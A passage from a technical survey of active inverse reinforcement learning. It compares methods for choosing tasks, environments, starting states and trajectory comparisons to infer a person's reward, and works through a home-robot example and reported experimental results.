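Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their technique is similar, but stress that their learner observes behavior and never questions anyone. In practice the difference is small. Amin and Singh contrast their model with interview methods that ask a person directly whether a reward is at least some number b, but the 2017 algorithm gets the answer to the same question, with b = −R_t(s), from a task in which the person has nothing else to decide. The known weaknesses of such interviews are therefore relevant to both algorithms.

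In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out that the standard gamble gives exact values only for a person who maximizes expected utility and makes no errors. Many people misjudge probabilities or give them the wrong weight. Suppose the robot's owner treats every chance of reaching the garden as ten percentage points lower than it is. The 2016 algorithm would then value the hallway at 0.72 instead of 0.62. If the robot later had to choose between staying in the hallway and a fixed schedule that spends 65% of the discounted time in the garden and the rest in the nursery, it would choose the hallway, although the owner values the schedule at 0.65 and the hallway at only 0.62. Wakker and Deneffe avoid the problem by comparing pairs of gambles with the same probabilities, so that any distortion cancels out.

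Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a person choosing between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they already have €1,000 and to take the €50 if they have nothing. When they asked 15 lab members about a small decision problem, 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned. A policy that assigns one action to each state cannot represent those answers.

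The 2017 algorithm avoids both problems. Chance decides only where the robot starts, and the owner chooses an action for each starting place separately, so there are no probabilities to weigh. Lazzati and Metelli proved that if the outcome of every action is certain, a person's attitude to risk does not change which policies are optimal. They also proved that a learner who knows the reward and sees all the optimal policies for every possible set of dynamics and rewards can determine the person's attitude to risk exactly. In principle, a learner with full control could find θ* from tasks without gambles and then use gambles to learn how the person treats risk. Their proof does not establish how many tasks the second step would take.

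### Choices near indifference

A more serious problem with both algorithms is that binary search brings the person closer and closer to indifference. After k tasks, the midpoint is at most 2^−k from the true reward, so the next choice depends on a difference no larger than that. In the garden, the seven totals are 0.85, 0.35, 0.10, −0.025, 0.0375, 0.0063 and −0.0094. In the seventh task, the owner has to send the robot away because staying is worse by 0.0094, although the garden and the nursery differ by 1.45. Chajewska and colleagues report that people's answers are most reliable far from the indifference point and least reliable right next to it.

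The learner cannot recover from a wrong choice by the owner, because it never returns to the half of the interval it discarded. Suppose the owner makes a mistake in task 4, where the difference is 0.025, and leaves the robot in the garden. The learner concludes that the garden is worth at least 0.875. Even if the owner makes no further mistakes, the search ends at 0.883, which is off by more than three times the tolerance.

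The error stays small if the owner makes mistakes only on small differences. Suppose the owner always chooses correctly when the difference is more than 0.05 but may choose either way when it is less. Any mistake then occurs at a midpoint within 0.05 of the true reward, and later correct choices lead back toward that midpoint, so the final estimate is off by at most 0.05 + 2^−k. This bound is about 0.081 after five tasks and 0.058 after seven, but no number of tasks can guarantee an error below 0.05. The logarithmic count holds only down to the smallest difference that the owner can reliably act on.

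Real people also make mistakes on larger differences, only less often. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study a search of this kind. Its n settings are in order, a yes becomes more likely from each setting to the next, and the searcher looks for the point where yes and no are equally likely. Finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population is a problem of the same form. If the searcher will accept any setting where the probability of a yes is within q of one half, the leading term of the number of answers needed is

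ln n / (2q²)

Suppose the robot's owner chooses correctly only 52.5% of the time when the difference is 0.01, and the learner tries 100 possible task rewards for the garden. With n = 100 and q = 0.025, this gives about 3,700 choices instead of seven. All the places can still share the same tasks, and the count still grows only logarithmically with n. But halving q quadruples the count, so the number of choices required for greater precision near indifference no longer grows logarithmically.

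Chajewska and colleagues conclude that finding a person's exact values is virtually impossible. They stop asking once the expected loss from acting on the current estimate is small enough, which often makes the last and least reliable questions unnecessary.

### Building the tasks

Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that a learner can change a person's environment at will, and Amin and colleagues concede that their theorem relies on a strong assumption. The 2017 algorithm needs less freedom than the theorem allows, since it uses only one environment. But that environment is odd, because it must allow starting in any state, staying there forever and moving from there to the reference state in one step. In the home, the robot has to go through the hallway to get from the garden to the dock, so someone would have to carry it to make the trip in one step. For a car, the states might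 include the moment before a collision, where no driver can stay.

The 2016 algorithm needs a new environment for every round and every gamble, and it must be able to create direct moves between any two states. In the mazes from Amin and Singh's experiments, the experimenter can add walls but cannot make a single step lead from a bottom corner to a top corner. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider easy changes, such as moving objects or adding obstacles, which give the learner a much narrower choice of environments.

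Task rewards are easier to change than walls, but the person has to treat them as real. In task 7, the owner must weigh a bonus of 0.6094 against a dislike of having the robot in the nursery, and act on the difference. To measure a dislike, the learner has to offer enough to overcome it. In tasks 3, 4 and 7, the owner's best choice is to leave the robot in the nursery for good. This does little harm in the example, but if θ* contains a person's concerns about safety, the learner would be rewarding the person for setting them aside. Such a search could only be done in a simulation or on paper.

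Despite these limits, the theorem shows in principle that when a person acts optimally, any ambiguity about the reward that matters for behavior comes from the choice of tasks. A learner that can set any task can make this ambiguity arbitrarily small within a few tasks.

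## Choosing among a limited set of environments

Most learners have to choose from a fixed list of environments, such as the mazes a laboratory owns or the layouts a household can create by locking doors. Demonstrations take up someone's time, so the learner should start with the environments it will learn the most from. Researchers have ranked environments by how many candidate rewards a demonstration would rule out, how much harm the learner's remaining uncertainty could cause, and how strongly the person's behavior responds to each part of the reward. These methods all change only the environment, without adding a task reward.

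### Ruling out as many rewards as possible

Amin and Singh measure the learner's uncertainty by the volume of the consistent set. Their learner knows the range of possible rewards and the dynamics of every environment on its list. In each round, it takes three steps:

1. For each environment, find every policy that would be optimal there under at least one consistent reward.
2. For each of these policies, calculate the volume of the consistent set that would remain if the person demonstrated it. The largest of these volumes is the environment's worst case.
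3. Choose the environment with the smallest worst case, watch the person act in it and drop the rewards that the demonstration rules out.

Suppose the home robot's owner can lock the nursery, the garden, both or neither, and the robot sees the owner's whole policy each time. The table gives the worst cases as shares of the cube of candidate rewards:

| Environment | Before any demonstration | After one demonstration with all doors open |
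|---|---|---|
| All doors open | 29% | 27% |
| Garden locked | 38% | 11% |
| Nursery locked | 38% | 27% |
| Both locked | 50% | 17% |

The robot starts with all doors open. The least helpful answer would be to stay in the hallway, which would leave 29% of the cube. The owner steers it to the garden instead, which leaves 27%. Repeating this environment or locking only the nursery would now teach the robot nothing, because it already knows that the owner would choose the garden. Locking the garden is the best choice, since even the least helpful answer, heading for the dock, would leave only 11%. The owner keeps the robot in the hallway, which leaves 8%.

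After these two demonstrations, the robot can predict the owner's policy in all four environments, so further demonstrations in them can't shrink the set. Choosing environments well helps the learner reach this limit sooner, but the list of available environments determines the limit itself.

### How far the greedy rule can fall short

The rule is greedy: it optimizes only one round ahead. This can be a mistake, because the best single environment may not be part of the best pair. Amin and Singh proved that the rule still needs only slightly more environments than the best possible strategy.

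The proof relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. The volume that a given demonstration removes never grows as the learner collects other demonstrations, because each demonstration rules out a fixed set of rewards and earlier ones may have already removed some of them. For example, suppose both doors are locked and the owner prefers the hallway to the dock. This demonstration removes half of the cube if it is the robot's first, but only 17% if the robot has already seen the owner choose the garden. It removes nothing if the robot has also seen what the owner does when the garden is locked.

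Let V be the volume of all candidate rewards, and let OPT_n be the largest volume that any strategy can guarantee to remove with n environments. The tolerance ε is a volume here. Amin and Singh proved that the greedy rule removes at least OPT_n − ε if it may use

B = n ln(OPT_n / ε) ≤ n ln(V / ε)

environments. If ε is 1% of V, the greedy rule needs at most 24 environments to come this close to the best strategy with five.

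To see why, suppose the learner has removed a volume f < OPT_n so far. Some environment must then remove at least (OPT_n − f)/n more, however the person behaves in it. Otherwise, the person could behave in every environment so that it removes less than this. By submodularity, n environments together remove at most the sum of what each would remove now, so with this behavior any n environments would remove less than OPT_n − f in total. This contradicts the best strategy's guarantee of removing OPT_n with n environments.

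Each greedy round therefore closes at least 1/n of the gap. After B rounds, the gap is at most OPT_n (1 − 1/n)^B, which is at most OPT_n e^(−B/n). Setting this last bound equal to ε gives the formula.

However, volume is a poor measure of accuracy when the reward has many entries. With 100 unknown entries, a learner can rule out 99% of the cube and still have a cube left whose sides are 95% as long. Shrinking each side to 1% of its original length would require ε to be 0.01^100 times V, which raises the bound to about 460n environments. The theorem shows that greedy selection compares well with other strategies, but not that a few environments are enough to find the reward.

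### A test in 10×10 mazes

Amin and Singh tested the rule on a simulated animal in a 10×10 grid where the experimenter can add walls. They gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest 0, with γ = 0.8. The learner had to find the rewarding squares and determine that five of them were each worth a tenth of the best one.

The learner cannot apply the exact rule here because the grid has 180 places for an inner wall, which makes 2^180 possible mazes, and the consistent set has 100 dimensions. Instead, it draws ten random mazes in each round and chooses among them. It also draws 1,000 rewards from the consistent set by hit-and-run sampling, which repeatedly picks a random direction and moves to a random point of the set along it. The learner estimates the volume a demonstration would remove from the set as the share of these rewards that the demonstration would rule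 out.

After each round, the learner has to name one reward. It uses a version of Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule that takes all the mazes into account and favors rewards with small entries. Amin and Singh measured the error on the worst square and averaged it over 20 simulations:

| Method | Rounds | Largest error on any square |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Best random selection | 25 | 0.97 |
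| Greedy selection | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy selection | 25 | 0.27 |

The single-maze result is the best that Amin and Singh found after trying 100 random mazes with several settings of the margin rule. Using several mazes is much better than using one, even if the learner picks them at random. But random selection still left an error of 0.97, so the learner could mistake a square worth 1 for an empty one. Random selection also seemed to stop improving, while greedy selection kept improving.

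The greedy learner drew its ten candidates from the same distribution as one of the two random methods, so its advantage over that method came from choosing among them rather than from access to better mazes. However, the comparison assumes that the person acts optimally and that the learner sees the right action for all 100 squares in every round. A single wrong action could permanently remove the true reward from the consistent set.

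### Choosing by what an error would cost

The volume rule also doesn't account for how much an uncertainty matters. It treats two open questions the same if each would split the consistent set in half, even if a mistake about one could lower the owner's reward by 0.5 and a mistake about the other by only 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead choose the environment in which the learner expects its own best plan to do worst.

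Their learner starts with a prior distribution over rewards, a list of environments and a limited number of rounds. It sees trajectories instead of whole policies and assumes that the person chooses better actions more often but not always. After observing trajectories in several environments, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × Π [ exp(c Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(c Q(s, a′)) ]

The product runs over every observed state s and action a, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then acting optimally under θ in the environment where the person took it. c measures how reliably the person picks the better action. A mistaken action makes the true reward less probable but does not rule it out, so the learner can recover.

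The learner then draws rewards from this distribution and looks for the environment E that achieves

max over E of min over π of average over θ [ best value in E under θ − value of π in E under θ ]

The expression in brackets is the loss from using policy π if the true reward is θ. The policy with the smallest average loss is easy to find because value is linear in the reward, so it is the optimal policy for the average reward. The learner asks for a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has a large average loss.

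Suppose the robot knows that the hallway's reward is 0.30 and the garden's is 0.85, but thinks the nursery's is equally likely to be 0.60 or −0.60. With the garden open, going there is best in either case, so the expected loss is 0. With the garden locked, the robot's best plan is to stay in the hallway for a value of 0.30, because the nursery's average reward is 0. This plan is optimal if the nursery is worth −0.60. If the nursery is worth 0.60, settling there would have a value of 0.57, so the robot loses 0.27 by staying in the hallway. The expected loss is 0.135, so the robot asks the owner to demonstrate with the garden locked.

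Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that when the largest expected loss among the listed environments reaches 0, the average reward gives an optimal policy in all of them, so the learner can stop. They did not prove how many demonstrations it takes to reach that point.

### Where regret-based choice helped

In a maze with three goals worth 1 and lava squares worth −1, the learner could add, remove or move obstacles and saw two trajectories in each version. After three rounds, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. It did this by blocking the way to goals it already knew, which forced the person to visit another.

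A learner that watched the same maze three times learned only about the nearest goal. Random mazes did not reveal all three goals either. In a second layout, random mazes still had not revealed every goal after eight rounds, even though Kleine Buening and colleagues had excluded obstacles that would trap the person near the start. Random obstacles rarely changed which goal was closest. These tests illustrate how the method works, but they involve only a couple of layouts.

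A broader test used five randomly generated problems with 50 states each and let the learner choose among 15 sets of transition rules for each state. This allows 15^50 environments, far too many to check one by one. The learner goes through the states, picks the transition rules with the largest expected loss at each, recalculates the values, and repeats until the values converge. Over ten rounds, rewards learned this way transferred better to 500 new environments than rewards learned from random or fixed environments.

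For larger problems, the learner cannot compute the full distribution over rewards, so it estimates one reward from each environment it has seen and a combined reward from all of them. It then picks the environment where optimizing the combined reward gives the worst results under the separate estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this in a continuous maze and with four simulated bodies learning to move. They added walls or changed gravity and body features to create 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing.

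Each method saw 50 trajectories. The table gives average scores in the test environments, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
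| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 |

In the maze, several random environments were hardly better than one, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the environments. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the gain came from having several environments, and choosing them added nothing. For Ant, all three methods did worse than random behavior. For Swimmer, behavior cloning scored 130 because the same swimming motion worked under all the changes in gravity and body, so a transferable reward is not always necessary.

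The learner watched the expert collect three targets from right to left in a single maze environment and inferred a reward for collecting them in that order. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, this reward penalized the agent for collecting the others. The reward learned from chosen environments did not favor any order.

In *AMBER*, Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues (2024) take a related approach based on entropy. Their algorithm generates environments in which the person's behavior is as uncertain as possible. In the nursery example, locking the garden would again be the right choice, since the owner is equally likely to steer to the hallway or to the nursery. With the garden open, the robot can already predict what the owner will do. Nitschke and colleagues report that the algorithm finds informative environments efficiently and improves reward learning.

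### Measuring how behavior responds to the reward

Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing environments, the first with a bound on how many demonstrations are needed to learn a transferable reward. They assume a softmax demonstrator with a known λ, a finite list of environments with known dynamics, and a reward that is linear in known features. In each round, the learner sees m trajectories from one environment. The aim is to keep the loss small in the worst environment on the list.

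Let V_E(θ) be the highest value, including the entropy term, that a person with reward θ can achieve in environment E. The slope of V_E with respect to one entry of the reward is how often the person collects that entry. The Hessian H_E, the matrix of second derivatives of V_E, therefore measures how much behavior changes when the reward changes. For a reward change v, this sensitivity is vᵀH_E v. If it is 0, demonstrations in E cannot measure v.

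In the two-place home with only a dock and a hallway, the owner's choice depends on b + wk. Here b is the extra reward for choosing to head for the hallway, and k the extra reward for being there. The weight w is 0.9 when the robot's actions always work. If the owner heads for the hallway with probability p, the Hessian for one choice is

H_E = [ p(1 − p) / λ ] · u uᵀ, with u = (1, w)

The factor in brackets is the rate at which p rises with b. This environment provides information only along the direction u. Raising k by 1 and lowering b by 0.9 has a sensitivity of 0, which matches the earlier finding that these changes cancel.

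A known task reward can change the factor in brackets but not u. Suppose an errand subtracts 0.30 for each step that begins in the hallway. The owner is then indifferent, p falls from 0.937 to 0.5, and the factor rises from 0.59 to 2.5. Each choice carries about four times as much information, but that information still concerns only the sum b + 0.9k.

### From information to loss

The same matrix also determines how much value the learner loses when its reward estimate is wrong. Suppose the learner uses the policy that is optimal for its estimate. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its graph is a straight line that touches V_E at the estimate. The learner's loss is the gap between V_E and this line at θ*. For a small error Δ, the gap is about ½ ΔᵀH_E Δ.

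An error therefore does harm in an environment only if behavior there responds to it, and in that case demonstrations there can also correct it. Villin and colleagues use this link to choose environments. They add up the Hessians of all rounds so far to get the accumulated information 𝓗, and define the gain of an environment as

g(E) = max over v of (vᵀH_E v) / (vᵀ𝓗 v)

The maximum is taken over every direction in which some environment on the list provides information. A large gain means that E would provide a lot of information in a direction where the learner has little. Once the estimate is reliable, the loss in E is provably at most g(E) times a factor that is the same for every environment, so the environment with the largest gain also has the largest bound on the loss.

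The method has two phases. In the first, the learner cycles through the whole list, which is called round-robin selection. This warm-up is necessary because the Hessians depend on θ*, and a poor early estimate could make the wrong environment look informative. In the second phase, the learner repeats these steps:

1. Find the reward whose softmax policies best match how often the person visited each state and took each action.
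2. Use this reward to estimate the Hessian and the gain of every environment.
3. Ask for a demonstration in the environment with the largest gain.

Suppose the two-place home has three environments. In one, the actions always work, and in the others, the wheels slip 1% or 25% of the time. If the robot has seen one choice in each, and its estimate is accurate, the gains are:

| Environment | p | w | p(1 − p)/λ | Gain |
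|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions always work | 0.937 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Wheels slip 1% of the time | 0.934 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Wheels slip 25% of the time | 0.794 | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.00 |

The first two environments provide nearly the same information, which the robot has already seen twice, so it chooses the third. A demonstration there halves the third environment's gain to 0.50 and hardly affects the others. The robot then picks the first environment, which lowers the gains of both near-duplicates, and returns to the third. From then on, it divides its demonstrations about equally between the third environment and the near-duplicates. Round-robin selection would use two thirds of the demonstrations on the near-duplicates, or 99% if there were 99 near-duplicates.

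### Why the length of the list drops out

Theorem 3.6 of Villin and colleagues makes this advantage precise. Let d_U be the number of independent directions about which at least one environment on the list provides information. After n rounds with m trajectories each, the loss in the worst listed environment is, with high probability, at most of order

d_U · d_eff / (nm)

apart from logarithmic factors. The effective dimension d_eff adjusts d_U for noise. It equals λ d_U if the person's choices are the only source of randomness, and it can be larger if the environments are random too. The theorem requires the warm-up to take at most half of the rounds and limits the number of trajectories per round. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound.

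The number of environments does not appear in this rate, because each new demonstration multiplies the determinant of 𝓗 by at least 1 + g, where g is the gain of the chosen environment. The determinant is a product of d_U factors, each of which grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds n. Its logarithm therefore grows no faster than about d_U log n, and the average gain over n rounds is at most of order d_U log(n)/n. Because the learner always picks an environment with about the largest gain, no other environment on the list can offer a much larger one.

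For round-robin selection, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. If 100 environments provide information about only ten directions, active selection improves the bound by a factor of ten. If there are fewer environments than directions, the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

The list does affect the length of the warm-up, which is the weak point of the guarantee. The learner must collect a minimum amount of information in every identifiable direction, and this minimum grows with the fourth power of the trajectory length. Villin and colleagues used trajectories of 100 steps and λ = 0.05 in their experiments. With these settings, their formula requires at least several million trajectories before the second phase may start, but the experiments used only 100 trajectories. The required warm-up length also depends on θ*, so the learner cannot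 calculate it exactly. Villin and colleagues instead set the warm-up to a third of the rounds, so the theorem does not cover their experiments.

### Lists with and without redundancy

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on lists of ten environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They controlled how well a reward learned in one environment on a list would transfer to the others. The learner received one trajectory per round, and the researchers repeated each test 20 times.

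When all ten environments provided the same information, choosing among them made no difference, and even imitation without a reward worked about as well. When the environments were all about equally different from each other, the active learner chose them about equally often, as round-robin selection does. Choosing helped most when the list was uneven. The learner then concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to the others and on the one most unlike the rest.

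The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 environments that were not on the list, multiplied by 100, after 100 trajectories:

| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Expected loss, as in Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
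| Behavior cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing by information gain without a warm-up reduced the loss by 9% on the even list and 36% on the uneven list, compared with round-robin selection. Choosing by expected loss was slightly worse than round-robin on the even list and better on the uneven one. Part of the loss in new environments comes from directions that no listed environment covers, and no selection rule can remove that part.

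The theorem probably does not explain these gains, because its bound for round-robin selection is no worse than its bound for active selection when each list has only ten environments and the reward has 100 entries. The redundancy in the uneven list was subtler, with some environments providing more new information than others.

Leaving out the warm-up gave better results in both columns. On the uneven lists, the loss in the listed environments rose steadily as Villin and colleagues gave a larger share of rounds to the warm-up. Compared with no warm-up, a share of one third raised the loss by about 15%, and round-robin selection throughout roughly tripled it. They suggest that the active rule may not need a warm-up because it already tends to begin with environments that cover new directions.

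### A hundred mazes, a third of them unsolvable

The second test used lists of 100 mazes on a 7×7 grid. The person received a reward for waiting at any of three goals, and the mazes ranged from almost empty to so full of walls that the person could not reach any goal. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that round-robin selection reached with 100. With a warm-up, it caught up after about 60. Active selection also did better when Villin and colleagues used lists of 5 and 20 mazes.

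They also tested a version that picks all the mazes in advance, for cases where the person is available only once. It has no demonstrations yet, so it calculates the Hessians for a reward of zero. This had worked fairly well on the lists of ten environments, but in the mazes it did worse than round-robin selection. Much of the benefit in the mazes seems to come from using earlier demonstrations to choose the next maze.

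The active learner often chose mazes in which every goal was out of reach. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who warn that random walls can create unsolvable mazes that provide no information. A maze that confines the demonstrator to one square does provide no information. But if a softmax demonstrator can still move around and wanders evenly, this shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. From one such trajectory, the learner can infer that many squares hold no reward.

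This finding depends on the model of the person. A perfect optimizer who is indifferent may do anything, so wandering would not be good evidence. Real people might stop when every goal is blocked, and the learner would infer that they like waiting where they are. Villin and colleagues' analysis allows for small deviations from the model, but their experiments used only simulated demonstrators who follow it exactly.

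### The cost of choosing

All of these rules need a model of each environment before anyone acts in it, because the learner has to predict what a person with each candidate reward would do there. After k rounds, choosing by expected loss requires solving a number of planning problems proportional to k times the number of environments. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that five rounds with the simulated bodies took between half a day and a full day on one machine. To save time, they considered only five randomly drawn environments in each round.

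Information gain takes less computation because the learner can reuse the policies it computed when estimating the reward. Calculating it still requires one optimal policy for each environment, and Villin and colleagues have so far tested it only on problems small enough to list every state and action. They suggest representing the reward with a neural network and calculating the Hessians only for its last layer, but have not tried this.

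## Choosing what to ask within an environment

After choosing an environment, a learner can still decide where the person starts, how long a demonstration lasts, or which two trajectories the person compares. Some of these choices reveal far more about the reward than others.

### Asking about one state at a time

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) proposed the first method of this kind. The learner names a state s, and the person gives the action to take there. The person takes action a with probability proportional to exp(c Q(s, a)), as in the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

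To choose a state to ask about, the learner draws many rewards from its current beliefs and calculates how likely a person with each reward would be to take each action in each state. For each action, it sorts these probabilities into equal bins between 0 and 1 and measures their spread by the entropy −Σ μ(k) log μ(k), where μ(k) is the share in bin k. It averages the entropy over the actions and asks about the state with the highest average.

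In a simple test, 21 states formed a line from −1 to 1, and the reward was highest near 0.15. After seeing the correct actions at both ends, the learner asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order. This is roughly a binary search, which the learner was not programmed to do.

The benefit of choosing which states to ask about depended on what the learner knew about the form of the reward. In a 15×15 grid with a single goal in an unknown place, a learner that chose the states needed about a third as many answers as one that asked about random states. Choosing the states had no apparent advantage in a 10×10 grid where every square had its own independent reward. Lopes and colleagues explain that when rewards are independent, an answer about one square gives little information about the right action elsewhere.

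### Expected information gain

For a driver, it is more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label a series of unrelated moments. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose a starting state s₀ and request a whole trajectory τ. They score each starting state by its expected information gain:

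EIG(s₀) = average over θ and τ of [ log p(τ | θ, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀) ]

Here θ is a reward drawn from the learner's beliefs, and τ is a trajectory a person with this reward might produce. The first probability is conditional on θ, while the second averages over all the rewards the learner considers possible. The score is therefore high if knowing the reward would make the demonstration much easier to predict. It equals how much the learner expects the demonstration to reduce the entropy of its beliefs about the reward.

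Suppose again that the home robot knows every reward except the nursery's, and assigns equal probability to 0.60 and −0.60 for that one. All doors are open, γ is 0.9 and c is 5. The home also has a cupboard that locks behind the robot, so waiting and pushing the door have the same result there. The robot can ask the owner to steer it for one step from the cupboard, the hallway or the nursery.

From the nursery, the best plan under either reward is to leave for the garden. Staying one more step costs the owner 0.195 in total discounted reward if the nursery is worth 0.60, and 1.395 if it is worth −0.60. The owner therefore stays with probability 0.27 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. The robot's overall probability for staying is 0.14, which gives an entropy of 0.58 bits. If the robot knew the reward, the entropy would be 0.85 or 0.01 bits, for an average of 0.43. The difference,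 0.15 bits, is the expected information:

| Starting place | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the reward were known | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hallway | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Nursery | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The robot should start in the nursery. If it chose the room with the least predictable answer, it would start in the cupboard and learn nothing. The nursery gives only 0.15 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question, and all of it comes from the owner's imperfection, because a perfect optimizer would leave at once in both cases.

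### How long a demonstration should be

A gridworld has too many possible trajectories for an exact calculation, so Bajgar and colleagues draw 20 rewards from the learner's beliefs, simulate two trajectories for each, and compare each trajectory's probability under its own reward with its average probability under all 20. To save simulations, they treat each trajectory as a noisy measurement of its starting state's score and start the next simulation from the state with the largest μ + 3σ, where μ is the estimated score and σ its uncertainty. The simple method needed about twice as many simulations to perform as well.

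The criterion was tested on simulated people in two grids. The first had 36 squares, with a goal worth 100 and mud, water and lava with unknown penalties. One corner was a "jail" the person could not leave. The second had 49 squares, each with its own random reward. In both grids, choosing the starting state by expected information left less uncertainty about the reward and led to better policies than the other rules, including random choice.

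One of the other rules, which Kweon, Hwang and Park published in 2023, adds up the entropy of the person's actions along the expected trajectory. In the first grid, a learner using this rule requested every demonstration from the jail, for the same reason that the robot would have chosen the cupboard.

The trajectories averaged 8.8 steps. One trajectory was much more informative than one answer about a single state, but less informative than the same number of answers about separately chosen states. The best length therefore depends on what takes up the person's time, and a long demonstration is better if they need a while to take in each new situation. In the first grid, a few squares held nearly all the information, so a single well-chosen action was almost as informative as a whole trajectory.

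### Asking only what could change the policy

A learner designed to infer the reward may keep measuring how bad lava is long after it has learned to avoid it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) offers a second criterion for learners that only need a good policy.

They use the immediate loss of an action, which is the total discounted reward that the person loses if the learner takes this action once and then acts optimally. The loss of a whole policy is an average of its immediate losses, weighted by state occupancy:

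loss = Σ η(s) × immediate loss(s)

If the immediate loss is below ε in every state, the policy's loss is also below ε. For every state and every alternative action, a label records whether the learner's own choice is at least as good, worse by less than ε, or worse by ε or more. The learner requests the demonstration that should provide the most information about these labels. Bajgar and colleagues call this criterion PAC-EIG.

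Choosing questions by how much they reveal about the overall loss would work less well. Suppose the learner can take a safe action worth 0 or choose between two others, one worth 50 and one worth −100, without knowing which is which. It takes the safe action and knows that it loses exactly 50. A criterion based on the size of the loss would then give no reason to ask anything, even though one answer could show the learner how to gain 50.

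The aim is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that under the learner's beliefs, the probability of a loss of ε or more is at most δ. With |S| states and |A| actions, Bajgar and colleagues proved that as long as no policy meets this standard, some state offers at least this much expected information about the labels:

δ (1 − e^(−cε))² / ( 4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| )

The proof begins with the learner's current policy, which takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. Since this policy also falls short of the standard, in some state its action is worse than another action by at least ε with probability at least δ/|S|. The same action is optimal with probability at least 1/|A|. Observing the person in that state helps distinguish these two cases, because the person is at least e^(cε) times as likely to choose an action that is better by ε.

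The learner's initial uncertainty about the labels is at most ln 3 · |S| |A| (|A| − 1). Dividing this by the minimum gain gives a limit on the expected number of demonstrations, the first such limit for active inverse reinforcement learning from people who sometimes choose badly. The limit is extremely loose: for a 10×10 grid with five actions, c = 4, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, it is about nine trillion, while a version of the method met the standard within 50 demonstrations. The theorem is useful in practice because it rules out getting stuck, as the learner in the jail example did. It also takes the learner's beliefs as given, so a wrong value of c could make a bad policy look safe.

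### When the choice of criterion mattered

The version that did well weights each immediate loss by how often the policy visits the state. In that 10×10 grid, the person could start from only two squares, so much of the grid was irrelevant. By the 50th answer, the weighted version had reduced the loss under the true reward to zero. The unweighted version did no better than choosing by information about the reward. In an 8×8 grid where the person could start anywhere, both kinds of information worked about equally well.

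A 2018 rule by Brown, Cui and Niekum performed about as well in the 8×8 grid. It picks the starting state from which the learner's policy risks the largest loss, but that may not be the best state to ask about. Suppose one state always leads to another. In the first state, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2. In the second, the rewards are 10 and −10. The learner does not know which action is which in either state. With γ = 0.9, the risk is largest from the first state because it includes the risk from the later choice, so the rule picks it. But asking about the first state lowers the average expected loss from 10.5 to only 9.5, while asking about the second lowers it to 1.

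All these criteria need accurate uncertainty estimates, which are slow to compute. In the 10×10 grid, sampling the beliefs took about five minutes per question. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the sampling with a neural network that estimates action values and their uncertainty. In 8×8 grids, the network's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method. Active learning with the earlier method stalled after ten questions.

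The new method also let the learner choose starting states in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states. The learner picked from 100 candidates and received ten steps each time. It did substantially better than with random starting states, whether it chose them using information about the reward or the 2018 rule.

### Comparing two trajectories

A person who cannot steer a robot well may still be able to say which of two routes is better. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, combine such comparisons with the choice of an environment. They describe a trajectory by features, such as its length and the terrain it crosses, and θ gives the weight of each feature. The person prefers trajectory A to B with probability

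exp(reward of A) / [ exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B) ]

Each round has four steps:

1. The learner proposes an environment, for example a street map with different surfaces.
2. It draws a varied set of weights from its beliefs and plans the best trajectory for each in that environment. It then finds the pair whose comparison has the highest expected information gain.
3. It repeats the first two steps for other environments, using earlier scores to decide which to try, and keeps the best environment and pair.
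4. The person says which trajectory is better, and the learner updates its beliefs.

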